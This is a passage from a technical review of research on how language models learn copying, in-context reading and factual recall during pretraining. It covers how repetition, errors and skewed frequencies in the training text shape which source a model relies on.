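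This is compatible with experiments in which copying comes before factual recall. Common word pairs are easy to store. "Of the" appears constantly in training text, and a model can predict "the" from "of" alone, without combining the tokens of a name or attending back to it. Facts about 50,000 people are numerous and individually rare, and recalling them takes the whole recall circuit. We should therefore expect a model to learn frequent pairs first, then copying, then rare facts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* found that models learn copying before rare facts. By the same reasoning, recall could come before copying if there were few enough facts and each was common enough.

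### Text that teaches a model to look back

Repetition in the training text helps to form induction heads only if it is reliable. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text built from natural word-pair statistics, varying two quantities. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A which had some token B after it. Reliability, P_B, is how often B follows again. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't was roughly

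P_B = 0.156 × P_A^−0.378

For heads to form, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of complete repeats. This makes sense because copying an unreliable pair often produces the "Mrs Potter" error and raises the loss.

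Training on natural text passages with fewer repeated pairs made induction heads weaker but didn't significantly change when they appeared. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

Exact repetition is only part of what matters. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, studied pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find them, they trained GPT-2 for one step on earlier phrases and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token of a later one:

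strength = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text just before it, and w and w′ are the weights before and after the step. A large gain suggests that the phrases are examples of the same pattern.

They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. Accuracy on tasks taught by examples in the prompt fell by 51% on average, compared with about 2% when they replaced the same number of tokens chosen at random. Larger models lost proportionally less accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 17.3 to 5.1 percentage points above chance, and the largest model's fell from 38.7 to 24.0.

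The drop was still 38% when Chen and colleagues left exact repeats intact. Accuracy on a plain copying task fell by 82% in that condition, so copying on request also depended on looser parallels. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, which would reward attention to distant text. But damaging other tokens that depended on distant text caused a smaller drop of 17.5%.

All the models had finished ordinary pretraining before this experiment. The experiment shows that damaging parallel structures can undo an ability, which is weaker evidence that a model needs those structures to acquire the ability. The tests also measured task learning, and reading a stated fact might depend on different features of the text.

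### From copying to reading

Exact copying is not enough to answer questions about the biographies. Suppose the prompt contains "Bertil Amos Quenneville came into the world in Leiden", followed by similar sentences about two other people, and then the question "The birthplace of Bertil Amos Quenneville is". At "Quenneville", the induction circuit would predict "came". At "is", it has no earlier "is" to match. To answer "Leiden", the model has to treat "came into the world in" and "birthplace" as expressing the same relation, link each city to the right person, and use the name in the question to choose among the three cities.

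A generalised induction circuit can do some of this if its keys hold meanings instead of exact tokens. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found such a circuit in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts attach arbitrary labels to short sentences, such as "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each compliment, and end with a new sentence to label. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the state at its label. Later heads match the class of the new sentence against these keys and copy the matching label. In one of the models, swapping an example sentence for one of the other class moved the answer by 2.87 nats, while swapping it for another of the same class moved it by only 0.08, so the keys carried the class and almost nothing else that affected the answer.

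With biographies, the model has to find a particular person, and a class such as "complaint" is not specific enough. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and examined the internal state at the end of the question. Early layers represented the name in the question, middle-to-late layers represented whether the relevant fact came first, second or later in the list, and the last layers represented the answer. In the intermediate layers, the state was roughly

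h(C, q) = c_C + a_p

where c_C depends on the list C, and a_p depends only on the position p of the fact that the question q is about. The same a₁, a₂ and so on work for different lists. To test this, Zhou took the average change in state between questions about the first and second facts in some lists, and added it to a question about the first fact in a new list. If the formula is right, the model should answer with the new list's second fact. Over all such changes in lists of four facts, the intended fact came out 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B, and almost never when Zhou added a random change of the same size.

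The method also worked for short paragraphs with four different wordings and unrelated sentences between the facts, which are close to what the biography test requires. The rates were lower, at 45%, 42% and 14%. These models therefore rely heavily on a fact's position in the list to find it, but they may also use other methods, given the low rate for Llama.

### Several abilities with different dates

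Reading combines several operations, which need not all appear at once. Three studies from 2026 traced them through the checkpoints of open models.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, like "Mary and John were out shopping, and John handed some juice to". The right continuation is "Mary", but copying favours "John", whose name appears twice. They tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John". Accuracy started near 50%, fell well below it and later rose to nearly 100%. In the smallest model, the low point was 31.7% at step 2,000. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily during this period, so the problem would not have been visible in the loss curve. Accuracy also fell below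 50% in nine more runs of the same size, with different random seeds, data orders or initial weights.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the errors to a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. They replaced the output of these heads with their average output on prompts without a repeated name, which shifted the scores towards the right answer in all three models. When they changed the name these heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name.

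Performance recovered as a different attention head learned to lower the score of the repeated name. In the smallest model, this head's attention to the second "John" rose from less than 1% at the low point to 85% a thousand steps later. Transplanting the head's final weights into the model at the low point closed 35% of the gap to the final model's performance. Equivalent transplants in the two larger models closed 68% and 41% of the gap. Copying and suppression are therefore partly separate, and a model can learn to copy names some time before it learns to suppress the repeated one.

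OLMo-1B also fell below chance early in training, to 43.7%. Replacing its internal state at the second "John" with one from a prompt without the repetition helped slightly at that stage but did great harm by the end of training. This matches the reversal in Pythia, but Dahiya and Blondin established the roles of individual heads only in the three Pythia models. They also do not establish why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training text.

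Gao and Gao tested OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for three abilities. Each prompt had four labelled sentences, with either two labels used twice each or four labels used once each. Each test used only thirty prompts of each kind. Both models copied repeated labels at the earliest checkpoint, which came after 21 billion training tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger.

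The second ability was to withhold a label when none had repeated. The smaller model gave a label on 60–73% of such prompts at its first three checkpoints and on 3–17% at its last three, so the change came between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The larger model was already down to 17% at its first checkpoint, so the evidence that copying precedes withholding comes only from the smaller model. The third ability was to choose a label by the class of the sentence it followed. This appeared in the larger model by 630 billion tokens and never appeared in the smaller one.

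Withholding also depends on whether it helps the model predict its training text. Gao and Gao trained tiny transformers from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. When labels that appeared only once still reliably indicated the answer, the models used them as readily as repeated ones. When the right answer to prompts with no repeated label was unpredictable, all four models that learned the task developed an internal signal for whether a label had repeated. If none had, they favoured the label from the examples much less strongly.

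Zhou tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 5 billion training tokens to the finished model, on lists of facts. To see how the model represented a question, Zhou switched the question from Alice to Bob in two versions of a list, one with Alice first and one with Bob first. The switch should change the model's internal state in the same direction in both versions if the model represents the question by name, and in opposite directions if it represents the question by order of mention. The cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, fell from 0.98 at 5 billion tokens to 0.25 at 17 billion and −0.61 at 42 billion. Accuracy on four-fact lists rose from 1.3% to 24.9% and then 50.0% at the same checkpoints, and reached 92.4% in the finished model.

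The last two studies used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so their dates can go side by side:

| Ability in OLMo-2 7B | Training tokens | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | by 42 billion (first checkpoint tested) | Gao and Gao |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | by 42 billion (first checkpoint tested) | Gao and Gao |
| Representing a question by order of mention | between 17 and 42 billion | Zhou |
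| Choosing a label by the class of its sentence | by 630 billion | Gao and Gao |
| Over 80% accuracy on four-fact lists | between 416 and 839 billion | Zhou |

The 24.9% accuracy at 17 billion tokens is about what a model would score by naming one of the four foods in the list at random, so it corresponds to the 33% baseline in Kim and colleagues' test. Researchers who date the use of context from the first rise above zero would mostly be measuring when the model starts to copy foods from the list indiscriminately. A threshold of 80% accuracy would instead show when it can find the right fact.

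## What repetition, errors and uneven frequency in the training text do

Whether a model learns to recall facts, to read them from the prompt, or both depends on how its training text presents them. Kim and colleagues showed this by training their eight-layer model on several versions of the biographies of 50,000 invented people. In the simplest version, each document gives a person's facts once. In the others, each document gives the facts in an opening paragraph and rewords them in a later one. They then put false values into some of the opening paragraphs and made some people appear far more often than others.

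| Training documents | Recall from weights | Use of context for unseen people | In a knowledge conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each fact once | develops | does not develop | – |
| Restate facts, no errors | develops | develops before recall | follows the prompt |
| Restate facts, 1% errors, everyone equally common | develops | develops, then falls to 31.5% | switches from the prompt to the weights |
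| Restate facts, 1% errors, a few people very common | develops | 84.0% | follows the weights for well-known people and the prompt for others |

In these experiments, the model needed repetition, contradictions and uneven coverage in its training data to keep the ability to use both knowledge in its weights and knowledge in the prompt, and to choose sensibly between them. People who prepare training data usually treat all three as defects.

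### Why restating a fact teaches both abilities

If a document gives Tarkington's birthplace only once, nothing earlier in the document helps the model predict "Tampere". Searching earlier text for the answer never reduces the loss, so training teaches the model only to recall the birthplace from its weights.

Kim and colleagues do not calculate how much copying lowers the loss on documents that restate a person's attributes, but we can. A person's four attributes carry about 26 nats, or 38 bits, so a model that can neither recall nor copy them has a loss of about 53 nats on a document that gives them twice. A model that can copy still has a loss of about 26 nats on them in the opening paragraph but almost none in the later one, without storing anything about the person. It can avoid the loss in the opening paragraph only by storing the facts.

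Copying removes half of the loss for everyone at once, so we should expect it to develop first. But it can't help with the opening paragraph, where the model can still reduce its loss a lot by learning about each person. In the experiment, use of context did rise first, and recall followed.

The calculation also suggests that once the model copies reliably, half of the statements in the training text do little to improve recall. The loss on the later paragraph is already close to zero, so the model learns little about the person from it.

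The model trained on restated documents without errors followed the prompt when it contradicted what the model had learned, even about people it could recall. Without a supporting paragraph, it gave the first token of the right answer an average probability of 0.998. But the opening paragraph had always been right in training, so it was still a slightly more reliable source than recall.

### When the prompt is less reliable than memory

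Kim and colleagues next replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in the opening paragraphs with false ones but left the true values in the later paragraphs. A document might give Tarkington's birthplace as Leiden and, a few sentences later, as Tampere.

At these rates copying is still very useful. Suppose that a fraction ε of the values are false and that an attribute has K possible values. The best a model can do by copying alone is to give the copied value a probability of 1 − ε and spread the rest evenly. Its average loss on that attribute is then

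−(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) − ε ln(ε / (K − 1))

For a birth city and 1% errors, this is about 0.11 nats, compared with 5.3 nats without copying. Only recall can remove the remainder.

The same assumptions tell us when a model should trust its weights over the prompt. Suppose the weights give one value, w, a probability of q and spread the rest evenly, while the opening paragraph gives a different value, c. If w is true, the weights are right and the paragraph is wrong. If c is true, it is the other way round. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

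w : c = q ε : (1 − q)(1 − ε)

and K cancels out. The weights are therefore the better source whenever q is greater than 1 − ε. The table gives the results for the three error rates. (These figures are also not in the paper.)

| Errors in opening paragraphs | Loss that copying leaves, per person | Share of the 26 nats that copying removes | Confidence above which the weights are the better source |
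|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 nats | 100% | none |
| 1% | 0.5 nats | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 2.1 nats | 92% | 95% |
| 10% | 3.9 nats | 85% | 90% |

The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. With 1% errors, the model at first followed the prompt when it conflicted with the knowledge in its weights, then switched to its weights as recall stabilised. With more errors, it switched sooner, as expected if the threshold is lower.

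The model trained with 1% errors gave an average probability of 0.997 to the right answer about people it had learned about, which is above its threshold of 99%. The model trained without errors gave 0.998 but followed the prompt. The two models had learned the facts roughly equally well, so the difference in their behaviour came from how reliable the earlier text had been in training.

### Losing the ability to read

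Relying on its weights makes sense for people a model knows well, but the model trained with errors also became worse at using the prompt for people it had never seen, where the prompt is the only useful source. When everyone appeared equally often in training and 1% of the values were false, its final accuracy on unseen people was 31.5%. Higher error rates lowered it further.

This score is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so the model must still have been taking something from the prompt. But the score is also close to the 33% expected from copying out of one of the three paragraphs at random, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the model found the right person a third of the time or had gone back to copying any value of the right type.

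To find out what had changed, Kim and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the question, where the model has to answer. Early in training, most of the attention went to the correct value in the supporting paragraph. Later it moved to the person's name in the question, which the recall circuit attends to. This happened even for unseen people, about whom the weights hold no information, so the model was apparently using its recall circuit for everyone. However, they studied only one model, and the evidence is correlational.

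In principle, the model could have distinguished the two groups, because its uncertainty differed greatly between them. Its answers about people it was trained on had an average entropy of 0.016 nats, so it was almost certain. It was still overconfident about unseen people, but the entropy there was 1.236 nats, about the same as for a choice between three or four equally likely tokens.

The model could have used this difference by checking its confidence first and reading the prompt if the confidence was low, but that would hardly have reduced the loss. Late in training it could recall nearly everyone in the training text, so relying on its weights was nearly always right. It failed on unseen people because its training no longer included anyone like them.

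This explains why the model no longer needed its reading ability, but an unused ability need not disappear. Kim and colleagues suggest that the training signal for the reading circuits kept weakening while weight decay (a small, continual shrinking of all the weights) degraded them. Weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause, given their settings. In the usual implementation, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay constant. The learning rate started at 0.0004 and followed a cosine schedule, and the decay constant was 0.1. A weight that got no other updates would shrink by about 27% over the 16,000 steps, and only about 6% in the second half of the run. Attention scores depend on products of weights, so they would shrink somewhat more, but this still seems too little to destroy a working circuit.

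It seems more likely that training actively worked against copying. A model that gives a copied city a probability of 99% has a loss of about 9.9 nats when that city is wrong. Before the model can recall the right answer, copying succeeds often enough to outweigh these errors. Once it can, copying brings almost no benefit, but the errors still push it to ignore the prompt. Recall may also have taken over the heads used for reading the prompt. A run with restated errors but no weight decay would help separate these explanations. Other small transformers similarly lose in-context learning during training, even without such errors.

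### Why rare people preserve the ability

When Kim and colleagues made people's frequencies in the training text follow Zipf's law and kept the 1% errors, accuracy on unseen people was 84.0% instead of 31.5%. They attribute this to the continued appearance in training of people about whom the weights store little information. The opening paragraph is a much better source on these people than the weights, so reading it continues to reduce the loss.

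They also varied how uneven the frequencies were. As in *How do language models learn facts?*, the i-th person appears with probability proportional to i^−α. Some arithmetic shows what this does to the training text. A run has 16,000 steps of 128 sequences, or about 2 million sequences. If each sequence contains a document about one person, the expected number of documents per person is as follows. (If a document covers several people, all the numbers rise in proportion.)

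| α | Most common person | Middle-ranked person | Rarest person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,600 | 29 | 21 | recall develops, but use of context declines |
| 1.0 | 180,000 | 7 | 4 | both abilities last |
| 2.0 | 1.2 million | 0.002 | 0.0005 | recall does not develop |

With α = 0.5, even the rarest person appears about half as often as in the evenly distributed text, which has 41 documents per person. The model can eventually learn nearly everybody, so the outcome is much the same as with equal frequencies. With α = 1, half of the people appear fewer than eight times, and the model's predictions about many of them remain uncertain for most of the run.

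The failure at α = 2 doesn't show that extreme skew prevents a model from learning to recall. The experimenters attribute the failure to most people appearing too rarely for the model to learn about them. This is surely right, because only about 2,000 of the 50,000 people would be expected to appear at all. If the recall test draws evenly from all 50,000, a model that perfectly remembered everyone it had seen would score about 4%.

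On this account, the model must keep encountering people whose facts it has not yet learned. A skewed distribution, such as one that follows Zipf's law, is only one way to provide them. Adding new people throughout training, all equally common, should work as well. Kim and colleagues did not try this, but it would be a good test of their explanation. In ordinary text, most names are rare and new ones keep appearing, so it provides such people in both ways.

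### How confidence comes to decide between the sources

Earlier studies found that fully trained language models tend to stick with the knowledge in their weights for facts they are confident about, and follow the prompt for less familiar ones. The experiments with skewed text show how ordinary next-token training can produce this behaviour.

In the skewed text, a person's frequency strongly predicts the probability the model gives to that person's true attributes, so the model trains on cases both above and below the 99% threshold. When a person is very common, the model's confidence is above 99%, and it predicts better by ignoring a conflicting value in the opening paragraph. Its confidence is well below 99% for a rare person, so copying the value works better. Choosing the source based on confidence therefore gives a lower loss than always using the same one.

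Skewed frequencies are not enough without errors. Kim and colleagues trained two models on skewed text, one with no errors and one with 1% errors, and tested both on prompts that contradicted what they had learned about people who appeared often in that text. They also found the attention heads in each model that contributed most to using context, and multiplied their activity by a constant. The percentages show how often the answer matched the weights or the prompt.

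| Strength of the heads | No errors: weights | No errors: prompt | 1% errors: weights | 1% errors: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 88.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Half | 42.75% | 40.0% | 98.25% | 0.5% |
| Normal | 19.5% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 1.75% |
| Double | 9.25% | 81.75% | 74.75% | 17.5% |

At normal strength, the model trained without errors followed the prompt on 69.5% of these questions, while the model trained on text with 1% false values did so on only 1.75%.

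With the heads that read the prompt switched off, the model trained without errors gave the true answer 88% of the time, although the false paragraph was still in the prompt. It had stored the facts and could retrieve them, but these heads normally outweighed what it retrieved. This is better evidence that a model follows the prompt even when it contradicts facts the model has stored than the preference rates alone, which also count facts the model could not have recalled.

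The model trained with errors was much harder to change. Doubling the strength of its heads raised its use of the prompt only to 17.5%. Training may have left these heads with so little influence that it was still small when doubled. The experimenters chose the heads separately for each model, so the two sets may also differ in how much of the reading circuit they include. At half strength, 17% of the first model's answers matched neither source, which suggests that the intervention sometimes mixes the two instead of selecting one.

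Heads also may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) discusses earlier work in which "context heads" and "memory heads" swapped roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The table shows that certain heads matter for one kind of false biography, but they might not have the same effect with a different kind of prompt.

The confidence threshold is also an idealisation. A perfect predictor would switch abruptly from the prompt to its weights at a confidence of 1 − ε, but in the experiments preference for the weights rises more gradually with confidence. Later training can change this relationship. Instruction tuning made two larger models follow the prompt much more often.

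### Did the model run out of room?

In the runs with 100,000 and 200,000 people, the model learned to use the context, but its recall never rose. Kim and colleagues suggest that the number of people exceeded the model's capacity, but this seems unlikely.

At 38 bits per person, the facts amount to 3.8 million bits for 100,000 people and 7.6 million for 200,000. The model has eight layers of width 512, which gives it about 25 million parameters (8 × 12 × 512²) outside the token embeddings. It would have to store 0.15 bits per parameter for the smaller population and 0.30 for the larger.

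In a 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge models of this kind can store. They trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies, and calculated the minimum information each model must have stored to reach its final loss. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and they learned the data almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. When every fact appeared 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. These totals include the information in people's names. Names would add about ten bits per person here, but the larger population would still need only about 0.4 bits per parameter.

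Other measurements support this. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found a capacity of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, using random sequences instead of facts. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained a model that passes its input through the same 11 layers several times. With a width of 192, those layers have only about 5 million parameters. After 350 exposures to each person, the model held roughly 95–97% of the information about five attributes of 100,000 people.

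The closest comparison is *How do language models learn facts?*, which used the same numbers of layers, heads and training steps, and the same width and batch size. (It gives its model's size as 44 million non-embedding parameters, but the dimensions it lists come to about 25 million, plus some 16 million for the vocabulary table.) With the warm-up schedule, that model got 94.92% of the attributes right for 128,000 people. Each person's six attributes total about 59 bits, so the whole population's come to about 7.5 million bits, almost exactly as much information as in the facts the other model failed to learn about 200,000 people.

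The way recall failed is also strange for a model that has run out of capacity. If it could hold facts about only 50,000 people, we might expect it to recall about half of 100,000. A curve that never rises looks more like a model still on the plateau before recall begins. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed biographies with web text and found that learning could also change abruptly with the share of biographies or the size of the model. A larger model might therefore have succeeded in the 100,000-person run, but this would not prove that the smaller one had run out of capacity.

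### Too little practice, or a weaker signal

Alternatively, the model may not have seen each person often enough. The length of training was fixed, so doubling the population halved the number of documents about each person. Again assuming one person per sequence, each person appeared in 41 documents when there were 50,000 people, 20 when there were 100,000 and 10 when there were 200,000. All of these counts are well below the 100 appearances at which Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity had already halved.

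Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that several earlier studies underestimated capacity because they used short training and limited tuning. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and searched extensively for good training settings. The smallest width at which a model could memorise a set of facts perfectly then grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of parameters grew faster, because the embedding table grows with the number of entities. A failure after 10 or 20 documents per person is therefore very weak evidence of how much the model could eventually hold.

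But a lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, at least for 100,000 people. The successful model in *How do language models learn facts?* saw only about 16 biographies per person on average in the run with 128,000 people. The formula for the length of the plateau predicts that recall starts to rise after about 4,800 steps for 100,000 people and 8,500 for 200,000, both well within a run of 16,000 steps. Something about the restated documents, or the way the experimenters trained on them, must also have delayed the rise in recall.

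The restatement itself is an obvious possible cause. The model learns to copy early, so the later paragraphs soon do little to train recall. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a related shift, in which informative context during training moves learning away from the weights. Still, the opening paragraphs alone should have given the model about 20 chances to learn about each of the 100,000 people, and the other model succeeded with fewer. If restatement is the cause, it must do more than make the later paragraphs less useful. It could delay the formation of the recall circuit by drawing attention towards values in the earlier text and away from the name, but nobody has tested this.

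Another possible explanation is how much the wording of the biographies varied. Kim and colleagues had five training paragraphs per person, while *How do language models learn facts?* generated a new biography each time. Its tests with less varied text showed that shuffling the sentences was crucial and that the model also needed some variety in wording. The paper also tuned the learning rate in each experiment, whereas the settings for the restated documents list a single value.

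The rest of the training text can also greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of useless text with every useful one, their models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each useful fact, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Restated biographies aren't useless text, but the result shows that a model can store far less than its size allows.

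Two simple experiments could find the cause. Training the same model on 100,000 people with each fact given once would test the effect of restatement, and training it for longer on the restated documents would test the effect of exposure. Until someone runs them, the safest conclusion is that a larger population can delay recall much more than it delays use of context.

### Checkpoints of Pythia and Olmo

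Kim and colleagues also tested checkpoints of models trained on ordinary text, using countries and their capitals. Pythia-6.9B developed broadly like their small models. It learned to use the prompt before it learned to recall facts from its weights. When the two conflicted, it followed the prompt at first and gradually shifted to its weights, but it remained good at reading the capitals of made-up countries from the prompt. The small model trained on skewed text with some errors also kept its ability to read answers from the prompt. Olmo-7B went through similar stages.

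In every Pythia model tested, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the preference for the prompt minus the preference for the weights first rose during pretraining and then fell, and it fell further in the larger models. By the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the true capital in 86.8% of conflicts and the false one from the prompt in 5.3%, a difference of −0.82. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 55.1% and 38.9%, a difference of −0.16. The two models are about the same size, so something other than size must also strongly affect which source a model uses.

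The experimenters suggest that larger models rely on their weights over the prompt because they learn facts better and become more confident. This fits the small-scale results, but larger models may also be better at detecting that a sentence such as "The capital of France is Lyon" is unlikely to be true. Testing a small and a large model on facts they recall with equal confidence could separate the two explanations.

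None of these tests changed the training text, so they cannot show that repetition, errors or skew caused the pattern. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so they are useful for studying the effect of size but not of different kinds of text. Pythia and Olmo models were trained on different text, but they also differ in many other ways. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and rely on the small models for their causal claims.

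The choice of capitals is a further limitation. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the capital of the United States could appear 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Capitals are therefore like the people who appear most often in the skewed biographies. The confidence account predicts that models will keep to their weights on such common facts and follow the prompt on rare ones, and a test with capitals covers only the common facts. A better test would include facts of many frequencies and check whether the preference for the weights appears later, or not at all, for the rarer ones.

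However, using capitals somewhat strengthens the evidence about which ability comes first. A model should learn very common facts early, so if it could read from the prompt before it could recall capitals, it could probably also do so before it could recall rarer facts. The loose scoring of answers about capitals weakens this evidence a little, because a model could pass the reading test by repeating parts of its prompt, but repetition can't help when the capital isn't in the prompt.

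The apparently gradual change in preference may also depend on which checkpoints and questions the experimenters chose. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that OLMo3 and Apertus models switched back and forth during pretraining between relying on memorised patterns and learning from the prompt. On its tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 consistently generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. The Apertus models' scores on common benchmarks remained stable throughout, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the changes. A curve through widely spaced checkpoints could miss such reversals, and comparing only two checkpoints could get the direction of the trend wrong.

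## How the two strategies compete and share parts

When Kim and colleagues trained a model on biographies that contained a few errors and in which each person appeared equally often, it learned to read facts from the prompt and then largely lost that ability as its recall improved. Researchers had already seen something similar in a simpler task, where a model has to label an image. The prompt shows the right label next to another image of the same class, and each class keeps the same label throughout training. The model can therefore use the label in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, or memorise the label for each class, which they call in-weights learning. Either strategy solves the training task, so it is easy to see which one a model uses and when.

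### In-context learning that fades

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that training data favours in-context learning if items appear in bursts, if there are many rare classes, and if an item's meaning varies from one prompt to the next. Natural language has all of these properties. The two strategies tended to exclude each other, but they could coexist in a model trained on data with skewed, Zipfian frequencies. Recurrent networks trained on similar data did not develop in-context learning.

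Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning often disappeared with further training and gave way to in-weights learning. Most researchers at the time had assumed that once a model developed in-context learning, it would keep it. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve did not reveal the change. The finding left it unclear why in-context learning developed at all if training eventually favoured in-weights learning.

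### A strategy that needs both sources

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a model small enough to analyze in detail. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. The data are handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 images of each. Every training prompt has two labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, the query. One of the labelled images always belongs to the query's class, though it is usually a different drawing.

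Four tests distinguish the strategies. Suppose class A is always labeled 24 in training, B is always labeled 25 and C is always labeled 31, and the query is an image of A.

| Test | Labelled images in the prompt | In-context learning | Pure in-weights learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | A: 0, B: 1 | 0 | guess | guess |
| In-weights | B: 25, C: 31 | guess | 24 | guess |
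| Hybrid | B: 24, C: 31 | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | A: 25, B: 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

In-context learning appeared first and dominated on the flip test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, but the balance shifted until the model consistently gave the label from training. It still relied on the prompt, however. Even in a run 16 times as long, it was right only 0.08% of the time when the correct label was missing from the prompt (guessing among all the classes would give 0.008%). When the correct label was in the prompt but next to the wrong image, the model preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time.

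Singh and colleagues call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning". The weights hold the mapping from images to labels, but the model can use it only to choose among the labels in the prompt. It is as if a model could give Tarkington's birthplace only when the word "Tampere" appeared somewhere in the prompt, even in a sentence about someone else. This is reasonable to learn from these data, because the model never had to produce a label that wasn't in the prompt.

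### One layer changes and the other stays

At the end of training, the heads in layer 2 attended from the query to its correct label, wherever that label was, and copied it. A one-layer model can learn to do this, but in the two-layer model, layer 2 depended heavily on layer 1. Removing layer 1's contribution to the keys, which determine where a head attends, cut accuracy on the hybrid test from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%. Removing its contribution to the values, which determine what a head copies, cut accuracy to 59.3%.

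To find out why, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run. They put the final version of layer 2 into all the earlier checkpoints. Except at the very start of training, the combined models behaved almost exactly like the originals, and in-context learning rose and fell at the same times. The final layer 2 came from a model that no longer used in-context learning, but it still supported in-context learning when paired with an earlier layer 1. When they instead fixed layer 1 at one checkpoint and took layer 2 from later ones, the model's behaviour stayed as it was at the checkpoint that supplied layer 1.

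During training, the layer-1 heads change where they attend from the position of each label. Early on, they attend to the image, which is the previous token, so the state at the label contains information about that image. Layer 2 can then match the query to the image and copy the label, as in the induction circuit. Later, the layer-1 heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads turn the label into something like a typical image of its class, which layer 2 can match to the query in the same way. They could not verify this directly, but it would explain how the same layer-2 heads can serve both strategies.

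### Why a rival can help

Singh and colleagues tested whether the two strategies only compete, in which case in-context learning should develop most easily on its own. They changed the labels from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work. A new model then got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the final layer 2 from the original run and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly.

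That layer 2 might have been unusually suitable because it had supported in-context learning earlier in its own training run. The experimenters therefore trained another model only on prompts that the hybrid strategy could solve and in-context learning could not. This model's layer 2 also enabled a new model to learn in context, but only if the experimenters took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Before that it was too undeveloped, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching to the original data no longer produced any in-context learning.

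Experiments contradicted two simpler explanations. The hybrid developed at about the usual time even when the experimenters stopped layer 1 from attending to the previous token, so in-context learning was not a necessary step towards it. The experimenters also disabled the three layer-1 heads that had supported in-context learning and retrained the model from the same initial weights. In-context learning still developed, slightly later than before, which counts against the explanation that the random initial weights happened to contain most of an induction circuit.

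In-context learning appears because it lowers the loss, needs a layer 2 that also forms as the model learns the hybrid strategy, and develops faster than the hybrid. With 1,600 classes and five images of each, the hybrid was easier to learn and in-context learning never appeared.

### The toy model

Singh and colleagues put these ideas into a loss function that is simple enough to simulate in isolation:

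L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + m) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + k‖a⊗d‖²

Training adjusts the vectors a, b, c and d, and the stars mark their correct values. The tensor product a⊗b⊗c is the table of all products of one number from each vector, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries. a represents layer 1 when it supports in-context learning, and d represents layer 1 when it supports the hybrid. b and c represent the parts of layer 2 that both strategies use. Each strategy needs all three of its vectors to be correct, just as a circuit needs all its parts.

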